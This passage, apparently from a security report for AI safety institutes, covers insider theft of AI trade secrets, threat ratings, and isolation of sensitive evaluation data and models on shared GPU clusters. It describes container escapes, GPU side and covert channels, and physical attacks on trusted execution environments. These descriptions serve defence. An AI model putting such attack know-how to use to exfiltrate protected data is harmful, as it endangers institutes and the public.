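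Meanwhile a Chinese start-up offered Ding a senior post, and he later founded a company in Shanghai. It is hard to say whether anyone recruited him to steal, because the indictment dates his first upload to May 2022, a few weeks before the job offer. He spent five months in China from October 2022. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his US office while he was away, so the badge records showed him in the office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern.

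Google caught Ding in two stages. On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed within a week. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier files. About three weeks later, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

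Google's logs had contained the evidence for more than a year, but nobody had examined it in the right way. The delay between the two stages was avoidable, because an investigator who finds one suspicious upload can check the person's earlier transfers the same day. The judge later called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and a more careful thief might have avoided detection for longer.

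In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued, much as Schulte had, that many employees and contractors could open much of the material (Infobae, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months for the trade-secret thefts (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling (AP, *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer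 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

### Thefts that nobody reports

Two of these three thefts came fully to light through public events, when WikiLeaks announced what it had and Ding spoke at a conference. Model leaks can be just as visible. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. People noticed these leaks because the models were circulating online.

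Someone who steals CBRN questions to use them, or to pass them to a government, has no reason to publish them. Copying leaves the original file in place, so the institute doesn't miss it. An institute that discovers a theft may keep quiet to protect its partnerships, or to avoid revealing that the material is in circulation. RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the major state attacks they know about never become public.

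For these reasons, even having no reported CBRN leaks from AI safety institutes would prove little. Such institutes are also few and mostly young, so there has been little time for a case to emerge. The three thefts above show how theft can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. None took place at a safety institute, and none involved altered data.

### Adversaries and assets at an institute of 40 people

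A small institute has some advantages. Its staff know one another, and the list of people who can open the chemistry questions may be short. But it may have only one or two administrators, with nobody qualified to check their work. Its researchers also often take on several roles and accumulate the access that goes with each.

The institute can't expect to defeat every attacker. Thiergart says that SL5 will require industry and government to work together, so an institute of this size can't reach it alone. If a file would be a top-priority target for a leading state, the institute should probably not hold it, or should use it only at a partner with stronger protection.

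The table below rates how much attention each combination deserves. The ratings are judgements based on the cases and RAND's list of attacks, and an institute should change them to suit what it holds. The last column covers tampering, and the others cover theft or leaks.

| Adversary | Undisclosed exploits | CBRN questions and notes | Models without safeguards | Answer keys and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
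| Amateur outsider | Low: unlikely to know they exist | Low: same reason | Low: can download other open models | Low: little to gain |
| Criminal group | High: can sell or use them | Low: few buyers | Medium: useful for fraud and malware | Medium: may encrypt files for ransom |
| Careless employee | Medium: may paste one into a message | High: jobs leave many copies | Medium: may save one to a shared folder | High: may overwrite a file unnoticed |
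| Malicious or recruited researcher | High: buyers pay well | High: can photograph or memorise them | Medium: a large transfer is easier to notice | Medium: has write access but needs a motive |
| Outsider with a researcher's login | High: can copy them in seconds | High: same reason | Medium: needs longer to copy one | Medium: changes appear under the researcher's name |
| Administrator or contractor | High: can read every project | High: same reason | High: can copy one and hide the transfer | High: can alter files and logs together |
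| State agency | High: can use them at once | Medium: may have its own experts | Medium: can probably make its own | Medium: could gain from covert sabotage |

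## How can projects be kept apart on one shared cluster?

An attacker who takes over one researcher's account should be able to reach only that researcher's projects. Whether this holds on a shared cluster depends on how much of the underlying system the projects share. The table lists five arrangements, from most to least separate. In each one, projects also share everything listed in the rows above it.

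| Arrangement | What each project has to itself | What projects still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cluster | Servers, network, storage and control plane | Staff, and often the login system |
| Dedicated nodes | Servers and their GPUs | Network, storage and control plane |
| Virtual machines | An operating-system kernel | The server and the software that divides it |
| Sandboxed containers | A substitute kernel, or a very small virtual machine | The node's own kernel, reached only indirectly |
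| Ordinary containers | A private view of processes, users and network | The node's own kernel, reached directly |

### Machines, virtual machines and containers

Someone who controls every machine on the main cluster still has no path to a separate cluster unless people create one. People often do this by using the same administrator password on both, or by moving a file to the main cluster because the separate one is small and has a long queue.

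Dedicated nodes are servers that the scheduler keeps for one project. Other projects' jobs don't run there, so they can't read what a job leaves on the local disk or attack it through a shared kernel. This isolation usually fails because of configuration errors. In Kubernetes, one setting sends the sensitive jobs to the dedicated nodes and another keeps other jobs off them. If an administrator applies only the first, other projects' jobs can still run there. An attacker can also bypass the isolation through storage that ordinary nodes can mount, or through an administrator's account that can cancel the reservation.

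A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor runs several of them on one server. An attacker who breaks a VM's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, though this does happen. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes an October 2026 flaw that let a VM read its host's memory in live sandboxes at Vercel, a web-hosting company. Researchers ran their own code on the host only in lab tests, but reading memory would be enough to steal a set of questions. On rented bare metal like FAR.AI's, the institute would have to install and patch the hypervisor itself.

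Sandboxed containers put a barrier between a program and the node's kernel. gVisor handles most of a container's kernel requests itself, so hostile code has fewer chances to trigger a kernel flaw. Kata Containers runs containers inside a small VM. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide to its Kubernetes service, recommends both types of sandbox for model-generated code. GPU jobs weaken gVisor's protection somewhat, because gVisor has to pass their GPU requests on to the node's driver.

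Sandboxes, like other software, need patches. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed 18 flaws in two of its products, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). One flaw, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, let code escape from the company's OpenShell sandbox.

Ordinary Linux containers rely on two kernel features. Namespaces give a program its own view of processes, users and network devices, while control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. Because all the containers on a node share its kernel, one kernel flaw can let a program escape its container and get into the others. Attackers can still use old flaws to do this. In June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that attackers were exploiting a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for four years, according to *容器逃逸* ("Container Escape"), a page from the Taiwanese outlet iThome.

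NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to a node's GPUs, is another weak point in GPU clusters. Parts of it run with high privileges while a container starts. In July 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that let an attacker escape from a container. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) called it a severe threat to cloud providers that run AI jobs for many customers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, classes it as an untrusted search path, meaning a program looks for a file somewhere an attacker can influence. Its severity score is 9.0 out of 10. Version 1.17.8 fixes it, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit &lt; 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, was published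 on 17 July, and CISA recorded in it the next day that there was no known exploitation.

That flaw was one of several in the toolkit. NVIDIA had patched an earlier escape in September 2024, but iThome reports that the first patch was incomplete. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another flaw, published in July 2026, that lets an attacker change something after the toolkit checks it and before the toolkit uses it. Version 1.19.1 fixes this, and Red Hat lists no acceptable workaround for anyone who cannot update.

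Most GPU containers on NVIDIA hardware depend on this toolkit, which has now had three serious flaws in under two years. An institute can prepare for the next one by updating the toolkit within days of a fix. It should also not rely on a container as the only barrier between another project's users and the CBRN questions.

### Permissions, admission rules and network policies

Kubernetes also uses the word "namespace", for a named section of the cluster that holds one project's jobs, passwords and settings. The sandboxes that Conciatore and colleagues describe at the Swiss supercomputing centre are namespaces of this kind. A Kubernetes namespace is an administrative division, so two jobs in different namespaces may run on the same node, separated only by their containers. The protection comes from the rules that administrators attach to each namespace.

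Role permissions determine what each account may do. One role might allow a researcher to start jobs in the chemistry project's namespace and read their logs, but do nothing elsewhere. These permissions fail when administrators grant too much, which is easy to do by accident. In Kubernetes, anyone allowed to start a job in a namespace can usually read every password stored there, because the new job can load them. A researcher with permission to run evaluations may therefore be able to read the password to the project's data store.

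Admission rules check each request before the cluster accepts it. They can reject unsigned container images and any container that requests full control of the node or access to the node's own folders. Google Cloud recommends enforcing such policies across an organisation, so that each team doesn't have to remember them. The main weakness is exemptions that outlast their purpose. For example, an administrator may exempt a namespace so that someone can debug in a privileged container, and the exemption may still be there a year later. The rules also cover only requests that pass through Kubernetes, so if the same node accepts Slurm jobs or direct logins, programs started that way skip the checks.

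Network policies control which containers can connect to each other. Kubernetes allows all of these connections by default, and Google Cloud advises denying traffic between containers, between namespaces and out to the internet, then allowing only what each application needs. The cluster's networking software has to enforce the policies, and some common packages don't, so a policy can be configured and have no effect. An administrator can check this in a minute by trying a connection that the policy should block.

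### Sharing a GPU

The simplest arrangement gives each job whole GPUs. No other user's program runs on a GPU at the same time, so the main concern is data the previous job left in the GPU's memory.

The best-known example is LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read what another had left in a small, fast area of GPU memory. Tyler Sorensen discovered it in 2023 while working for the security company Trail of Bits. An attacker only needed to be able to run ordinary GPU programs, and containers did not stop the leak. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports a test on an AMD Radeon card that leaked about 181 megabytes for each question put to a small language model, enough to reconstruct the answer closely. The victim had almost no way to notice, because nothing logs such reads.

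The affected GPUs came from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said theirs were not affected, and Trail of Bits found no leak on the Intel hardware it tested. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD later created a mode that prevents programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears the registers between programs.

This flaw is not a current concern for an institute that uses H100s, but this type of problem may still matter. Earlier academic work had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, and Trail of Bits suggests this is one reason NVIDIA was better prepared. Slides from a March 2026 talk at the SoCal Linux Expo still advise operators to clear GPU memory automatically between users and to avoid sharing a GPU between different types of work.

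Giving a small job a whole GPU is wasteful, so operators often divide GPUs. With time slicing, programs take turns on the full chip. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) software lets several programs run on it at once, as *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) explains. These programs still share the GPU's cache and memory, which *Flex-MIG* (2025) describes as a source of interference. A project can reasonably use time slicing or MPS to fill its own GPUs, but both are poor barriers between projects.

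Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a chip in hardware. It can split an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, into up to seven parts, each with its own processors, cache and memory. According to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025), MIG protects users from side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing and other indirect signs. The parts come only in fixed sizes, which limits flexibility, and MIG doesn't help with a model that needs several GPUs.

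The newer *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) casts doubt on the shielding between MIG parts on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. The module counts how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory and moves busy regions closer to the GPU. All MIG parts share those counters and the driver that responds to them, so one user's activity slightly changes the delays that another user sees. From a separate MIG part, the researchers could tell which of several language models a neighbour was running and estimate the length of its prompts to within about five tokens on average, but they could not read the prompts.

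Researchers also built a covert channel that lets two cooperating programs signal to each other across the MIG boundary at about 8,500 bits a second. At that rate, a 200-kilobyte file of chemistry questions would cross in about three minutes, while the 140-gigabyte checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than four years. An attacker would first need a program running inside the protected project, so the risk comes mainly from malicious insiders and tampered software.

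NVIDIA replied that it did not consider the leak a security issue, because the signals are coarse and untrusted users do not share the link between such modules. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attacks don't need a shared link. NVIDIA is right that the side channel reveals little, but the covert channel carried data with few errors, so coarse signals are a weak reason to dismiss it. The attacks depend on how the GH200 moves memory, so they do not show that MIG leaks on ordinary H100 servers.

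An attacker may also be able to use a GPU to take over the rest of the machine. In August 2026, researchers flipped bits in the memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and gained full control of its host even though the card's error correction was on, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). H100s use a different type of memory, so the attack may not work on them. But an institute that lets staff test code on an old workstation should not assume that a container will protect the rest of the disk.

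A project in the most sensitive grade should have whole GPUs on nodes that nobody else is using, and the cluster should automatically wipe those nodes before anyone else gets them. MIG is good enough for dividing a GPU among members of one project who are all allowed to see the same data.

### Why ordinary rules miss the fast network

Even a correct network policy can leave two projects connected, because it applies to only one of the two networks that a typical GPU node uses. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on Isambard-AI, a British national AI supercomputer in Bristol, and tests a solution.

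Isambard-AI's servers use Slingshot, a fast network from Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Linux programs can use a Slingshot card in two ways. They can treat it as an ordinary network device, in which case traffic passes through the kernel, where network policies can filter it. They can also use RDMA, where a program requests an endpoint (a set of queues on the card) from the kernel once, then puts its data straight into those queues. The kernel never handles that data, so a policy that forbids all traffic between the chemistry project and its neighbours does not block RDMA traffic. By default, all containers on a node share the same access to the card.

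Slingshot divides traffic by giving each isolated group of programs a virtual network identifier (VNI), a number that the network card attaches to each packet. When administrators turn enforcement on, the switch delivers a packet only if the sending and receiving cards both have permission to use that number. The card's kernel driver keeps a list of who may use which VNI and checks it once, when a program asks for an endpoint.

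The driver normally recognises people by their Linux user ID, which works for Slurm jobs but not for containers. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, a user can often be root (the account with full privileges) inside a container and switch to any user ID there, including another project's. Second, looking up the real ID outside the container wouldn't distinguish users, because Kubernetes runs all its containers under a single Linux user.

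Their solution is to check the container's network namespace. The kernel gives each network namespace a number, and a program inside the container can't change it. For a job on two nodes, it works like this:

1. The researcher adds one line to the job description to request an isolated network.
2. A service in the cluster reserves a VNI for the job, say 1042.
3. As each container starts, a plugin reads the number of its network namespace and adds an entry to the node's driver that allows only that namespace to use VNI 1042.
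4. When the program asks for an endpoint, the driver compares its namespace with the entry and refuses if they differ.
5. The card labels the program's packets with 1042, and the switch and the receiving card drop anything that doesn't match.
6. When the job ends, the plugin deletes the entries. The service waits at least 30 seconds before it gives 1042 to anyone else, in case part of the old job is still shutting down.

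Watson and colleagues built this on Isambard-AI and tested it. Two containers with the same VNI could communicate, both on one node and across two. When the team changed one container's VNI, the connection failed. They then gave a third container the VNI and driver entry of the other two, as if an attacker had stolen them, but it could not get an endpoint because it was in the wrong namespace. This was a preliminary test of one attack, run by the people who built the system, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed but gives little evidence that it would stop a determined intruder.

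The isolation has almost no effect on speed. Small messages between containers took about 3.11 microseconds with or without it. Messages between programs outside Kubernetes took 2.22 microseconds, so Kubernetes added about 0.89. Peak bandwidth reached the network's limit of 200 gigabits a second in every case. On a smaller system with two nodes, Friese and colleagues had found differences of no more than 1%, and job start-up took 1.6 to 3.5% longer. Performance is therefore not a reason for an institute to leave the fast network open.

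Complexity is a better reason to hesitate. The Bristol team had to modify the driver, rebuild the nodes' system software and connect several separate tools. One of these tools, which gives containers access to the card, began as software for agricultural sensors and had gone more than a year without development. Some of the changes should be included in a future release of Slingshot's software, which would save others part of the work.

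The team also ran into practical problems that a small institute would probably face. Finished jobs kept their VNIs until someone deleted the job records, so the supply gradually ran out and the team had to set an expiry time. Each card could support only three isolated containers at a time. The most serious problem is that jobs on the fast network have to open folders on the node, so they run in a Kubernetes namespace with the strictest admission rules switched off. Watson and colleagues say this leaves a broad attack surface and undermines the cluster's isolation. A program that used those privileges to take over the node could rewrite the driver's list and join any VNI that the switch allows that node's card to use.

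Other fast networks need different tools. InfiniBand, which is common in GPU clusters, has its own partitions, and NVIDIA supplies two ways to connect Kubernetes containers to it. The containers can share a single device, or one network card can appear as several devices. Friese and colleagues also describe sRDMA, a research system that encrypts the traffic, which would protect it even if a packet went to the wrong place, but it needs programmable network cards.

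Giving each project whole nodes makes this much simpler. If every program on a node belongs to the same project, the switch only has to keep that project's network cards apart from everyone else's, and nobody needs to distinguish between containers sharing a card. If an institute rents its servers and doesn't control the switches, it has to ask the provider to set up this separation. It should then test the separation by trying to connect to the project's nodes from a node outside the group.

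### A model that researchers can use without a copy

The Bristol team also used this isolation to host a language model on Isambard-AI. Watson and colleagues say that demand from researchers, particularly users from the UK's AI Security Institute, prompted the work. The service runs a model continuously, and researchers send questions to a single address. Its software splits the model across several nodes and manages the queue of requests. The containers load the model's weights from storage that the administrators attach.

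If ten researchers want to test a model checkpoint without safeguards, the usual method leaves ten copies of it in their home directories. A shared service that runs the checkpoint needs one copy and sends the researchers only the answers. They also all test the same version with the same settings, which makes their results easier to compare. The answers still need a sensitivity grade, and an administrator can still copy the weights.

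The team tested the service with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on two nodes with four GPUs each. They sent it 20 requests a second, drawn from a public set of 53,000 conversations. The isolated service took less than half as long per token as two standard setups, one from the Bristol centre's guide and one from a tutorial for the software. It also produced about three times as much text as the Bristol setup. The same service without isolation also beat both setups, so isolation did not cause the advantage. The team thinks it improved the configuration by accident while building the service.

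So far this is a demonstration on a reserved group of nodes. The limit of three isolated containers per card also applies, which would restrict how many models or users the service could keep apart.

### Shared storage

Giving a project its own nodes does little good if every other node can open its files. On many clusters, the storage servers accept whatever user identity a node sends. Someone who gains root on an ordinary node, perhaps through a container escape, can then impersonate a chemistry researcher and read her directory, even if she has never run a job on that node.

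The storage server should therefore offer the sensitive directory only to the reserved nodes. This may not be possible on a cluster like the Center for AI Safety's, where the shared file system is spread over drives inside the compute nodes. In that case, the project needs a separate volume on the reserved nodes' own drives. The Bristol team did something similar for FRIDGE, the closed workspace it runs on Isambard-AI for sensitive data, using encrypted volumes on drives inside the nodes. The setup was comparatively simple, but its capacity grows only when the team adds nodes.

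Encryption protects data on a drive that someone steals or that the provider returns to the manufacturer, but it does not hide an open file from root on the node using it. Which machines can get the key matters more. Google Cloud recommends a separate key for each tenant, held outside the cluster, so that a mistake in one project's permissions does not expose another's data.

The same separation has to cover the logs, container registries and backups where copies collect. Popular open models can stay in the shared store if the reserved nodes have read-only access to it and check each file's hash before loading it.

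### The control plane

Every layer described so far relies on settings that an administrator can change. A person who controls Kubernetes can add themselves to the chemistry project, remove an admission rule, or start a container that opens the node's entire disk. The control plane also includes the Slurm controller, the provider's web console, the container registry and the switch settings, and an attacker needs to compromise only the least protected of them.

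Running two control planes, as the Swiss centre does, limits what an attacker can reach with one stolen account. An institute could give its sensitive nodes their own small Kubernetes cluster. This helps only if the two clusters have different administrator accounts and one cluster's administrators can't log in to the other's nodes. An institute with only two administrators may end up with the same two people in charge of both clusters.

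The control plane should also stay off the network that carries users' jobs. Watson and colleagues ran the control plane and users' jobs on the same nodes, which at one point left the Kubernetes controls unreachable from outside those nodes. They suggest moving the control plane elsewhere. Google Cloud advises strictly limiting who can open a shell in a container, log in to a node or use debugging tools there, because people with such access can read data even on nodes with hardware-encrypted memory.

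Monitoring tools are easy to forget because they seem harmless. In spring 2026, NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which monitors a server's GPUs, was open to the internet without a login on more than 2,000 servers, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The exporter reveals hardware and workload levels but no research data. Still, customers of some GPU clouds had installed it themselves, which suggests that those who rent bare-metal servers can't rely on the provider to secure it.

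### What dedicated nodes cost

Suppose an institute rents 128 GPUs in 16 servers and reserves two servers, or 16 GPUs, for sensitive work. If the sensitive projects use them 40% of the time, an average of 9.6 reserved GPUs, or 7.5% of the cluster, are idle.

The SoCal Linux Expo slides put the price of a GPU-hour at $5 to $12. At that price, 9.6 GPUs left idle for a year waste about 84,000 GPU-hours, worth $420,000 to $1 million. An institute with a long contract may pay less, so using its own rate would give a better estimate.

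That figure overstates the loss, because shared GPUs are also idle some of the time. If the rest of the cluster is busy 80% of the time, the 16 GPUs would have done 12.8 GPUs' worth of work in the common pool. Reserving them therefore loses 6.4 GPUs' worth of work, not 9.6. That lost work is worth $280,000 to $673,000 a year.

The institute could reduce this further in two ways. It could run the sensitive work, which averages 6.4 GPUs, on a single eight-GPU server, if jobs can wait for each other and none needs more than eight. An average of only 1.6 GPUs would then be idle, worth $70,000 to $168,000 a year. Or it could reserve both servers for two days out of every five and return them to the pool in between. It would then have to wipe the disks and GPU memory and reinstall the system at each handover, and a mistake would leave data behind on the servers, which the reservation was meant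 to prevent.

Buying a separate cluster is the alternative to leaving GPUs idle on the shared one. The same slides list an H100 at $30,000 to $40,000, so 16 would cost $480,000 to $640,000, before servers, power and staff. That is close to the cost of one year's idle time at the higher rates. For an institute that expects to do this work for several years, owning a small cluster may be cheaper than it looks, and it also gives the work its own storage and control plane.

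Dedicated nodes protect a project against people on other projects, and against outsiders who have stolen those people's logins. Neither group can then read data left behind on a shared node or reach the project's work by escaping from a neighbouring container. Dedicated nodes do not protect against administrators or the project's own researchers, so they would not have stopped Schulte, Williams or Ding.

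Against a loss like Trenchant's $35 million, spending $420,000 a year would roughly break even if it lowered the yearly chance of the loss by 1.2 percentage points, and spending $1 million would break even at 2.9 points. Nobody has the data to say whether a reservation lowers the risk that much. The institute's own loss is also the wrong measure for exploits and CBRN questions, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

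One reserved server with its own encrypted volume is probably justified for the researcher's 60 hardest questions, even though it will sometimes sit idle. The questions need little computing, and flaws like those in the container toolkit could let another job on the same node reach them. Her other 340 questions can run on the shared nodes, in an ordinary container with a wipe after each job. Before paying for a second server, the institute should make sure that ordinary nodes can't mount the protected volume, because the first server protects very little if they can.

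## Can data be hidden from the people who run the machines?

Many institutes rent their GPUs, so another company's staff look after the machines. An institute can encrypt its files on the provider's disks and on the network, but a program has to decrypt them before it can use them. While the researcher's 60 questions run through a model, the questions, weights and answers are unencrypted in the server's memory, where anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor can read them.

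The provider's control over the machines depends on what the institute rents. If the institute rents virtual machines, the provider runs the hypervisor underneath them. If it rents bare-metal servers, the provider doesn't run a hypervisor but still has physical access and usually a management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server and change its firmware. The institute's own cluster administrators can read memory too.

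Confidential computing is meant to keep data unreadable to all of these people, even the machine's administrator, while it is being processed. It does this by running the work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area.

### From an encrypted file to an answer

Suppose the researcher wants to run her 60 questions on a rented server with one H100. The steps below follow *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) and *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which both describe such systems.

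1. The institute encrypts the questions on its own computer and uploads only the encrypted file. The data key stays on a key server outside the provider's control. The institute has to trust whoever runs the key server, because they can decrypt everything.
2. The provider starts a confidential VM, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology. The processor creates a key for this VM and encrypts whatever the VM writes to its private memory. The provider can still switch the VM off. The institute has to trust Intel or AMD, and all the software inside the VM.
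3. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region of its memory. Data in that region is unencrypted, since the GPU has to compute on it. The institute has to trust NVIDIA's chip and firmware.
4. The driver inside the VM and the GPU negotiate a shared secret and derive a set of keys from it. To pass data across, the sender encrypts it and puts it in a buffer that the host can see, and the receiver decrypts it. Counters prevent the host from replaying old messages. The institute has to trust NVIDIA's driver software, parts of which are closed.
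5. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, a signed list of hashes of the firmware and software they have loaded. The GPU's signature traces back to a secret fused into the chip at the factory. The key server checks both signatures, asks the manufacturers whether they have revoked any certificates, and compares the hashes with approved values. The institute has to trust the manufacturers' services and whoever approved the values.
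6. If everything matches, the key server sends the data key to the VM. The program decrypts the questions, passes them to the GPU over the encrypted channel, and encrypts the answers before writing them to disk.

If an administrator adds a file-copying program to the VM's system software, the hash changes and the key server withholds the key. A routine driver update also changes the hash, so someone has to approve the new value each time. Schambach and colleagues found that the check took about 1.2 seconds, though they used a pre-production server on which they had to skip part of the verification.

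A Kubernetes administrator can still open a shell inside a confidential VM and read its data. Schambach and colleagues designed EnclaveX to prevent this. After a module in the VM's kernel hashes an approved program, EnclaveX releases the data key only to that program, not to the whole VM. It also turns off memory dumps. Some of the authors work for Scontain, which develops the software that EnclaveX uses. Their benchmarks measure EnclaveX's speed, not whether a determined administrator could get around it.

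The people who run the cluster should not also run the key server, or they could alter the software and approve it themselves. An institute with two administrators could give one job to each.

### What outsiders could check in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA publishes few details of its confidential mode. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out much of how it operates by modifying the open parts of the driver and intercepting calls to the encryption library on an H100 server.

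The barrier around the GPU mostly worked. In a scan of the GPU's control registers from the host, 7.94% of reads returned a value in normal mode, compared with only 0.02% in confidential mode. However, 1,042 fields were still readable in confidential mode, and NVIDIA has documented few of its registers.

They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves the headers readable, so the host can see when commands run and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. The time a transfer takes can reveal its size. The signal that the driver has finished wiping GPU memory is unprotected, so the host could tamper with it. None of these flaws exposed a dataset or a model, and the team reported them all to NVIDIA.

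Datasets and weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, whose main components are closed. The team saw CUDA fetch encryption keys but could not see how it used them, so they rated the security of this path, the most important one, as unknown. An institute that relies on confidential mode therefore has to trust NVIDIA's word that its data is protected there.

The H100's multi-GPU confidential mode also leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed, though it encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs. A 140-gigabyte checkpoint without safeguards needs at least two 80-gigabyte H100s, so the model's intermediate results would cross an unencrypted link inside the server. The newer B200 encrypts that link and has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, enough to fit the checkpoint on one chip.

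### How much slower it is

The performance loss from confidential mode depends on how often data crosses between chips and whether the software suits that mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested one H100 on Google Cloud. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) also used one H100 but repeatedly swapped models in and out of its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the loss being small.

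| Workload | Hardware | Effect of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (running a trained model), 7 and 30 billion weights | One H100 | 15% and 17% fewer tokens a second | Wang and colleagues |
| Inference, swapping models | One H100 | 31 to 41% less throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Inference, 8 billion weights | One H200 | Each token takes 35 to 74% longer | Schambach and colleagues |
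| Inference, standard software | One B200 | 34 to 39% fewer tokens a second | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, patched software | One to eight B200s | Under 1% to about 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training in one server | Eight B200s | Each step takes 11 to 13% longer, or 24% in a lower-precision format | Asad and Grunseid |

In confidential mode, computation inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. The delay comes from the commands the processor sends it, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one B200 test, a standard serving program sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens, which added 2.3 milliseconds, or about 50%, to a round that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid bundled all the commands of a simulated round into one, the slowdown fell from 141% to 4%. Some programs also make the GPU wait while each token is copied back to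 the processor, but a patch can remove this wait. The high H200 figures may therefore be partly due to the software.

When a model runs on several GPUs, the relative loss is greater for short answers. On eight B200s, it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Multiple-choice tests have very short answers, so an institute should plan for the higher figure, though the loss hardly matters with only 60 questions.

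Encryption also slows model loading. Data moves at about 10 gigabytes a second at best, compared with 52 without encryption, so a 140-gigabyte checkpoint takes at least 14 seconds to load instead of about three. This delays a team that tests one checkpoint after another more than a team that runs one model all day.

The evidence for training on a single GPU is indirect. Each batch of data moves to the GPU once, and most of the work then happens there. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that encrypting batches of 1,024 images took 6 to 9% of the running time on two GPUs. Text batches are much smaller, so encrypting them should take less time.

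In the same study, training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, far worse than the B200 result. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for multi-GPU training in confidential mode, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own GPU programs. Their figure is therefore a poor predictor of the slowdown on hardware that encrypts the link itself.

Training across several servers remains the hardest case, and neither team measured it. Confidential mode blocks RDMA between a GPU and the network card, so data has to go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU. At 10 gigabytes a second, the encrypted path would carry at most 80 gigabits a second, well below the 200 that Isambard-AI's network reached. A new standard called TDISP would remove the detour by letting GPUs and network cards read a confidential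 VM's memory directly. Linux began adding support for TDISP in February 2026, but the B200 system could not yet use it.

Confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's profiling tools, because detailed timings could leak secrets. Researchers who want to speed up their GPU code would have to do so elsewhere, with harmless data.

### Attacks on the processor

In 2025 researchers published TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks on processor TEEs that require physical access to the server. Both use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both attacks work because current processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. A TEE.fail attacker infers secrets from patterns in the encrypted traffic, while a Battering RAM attacker extracts them by making several addresses lead to the same place in memory.

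The TEE.fail attack recovered the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestations, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). An attacker with that key could sign an attestation for an unprotected machine, and a key server might then release the data key to it. On AMD machines, TEE.fail got around a defence that hides ciphertext. Gu and colleagues note that a compromised VM also undermines the GPU's confidential mode.

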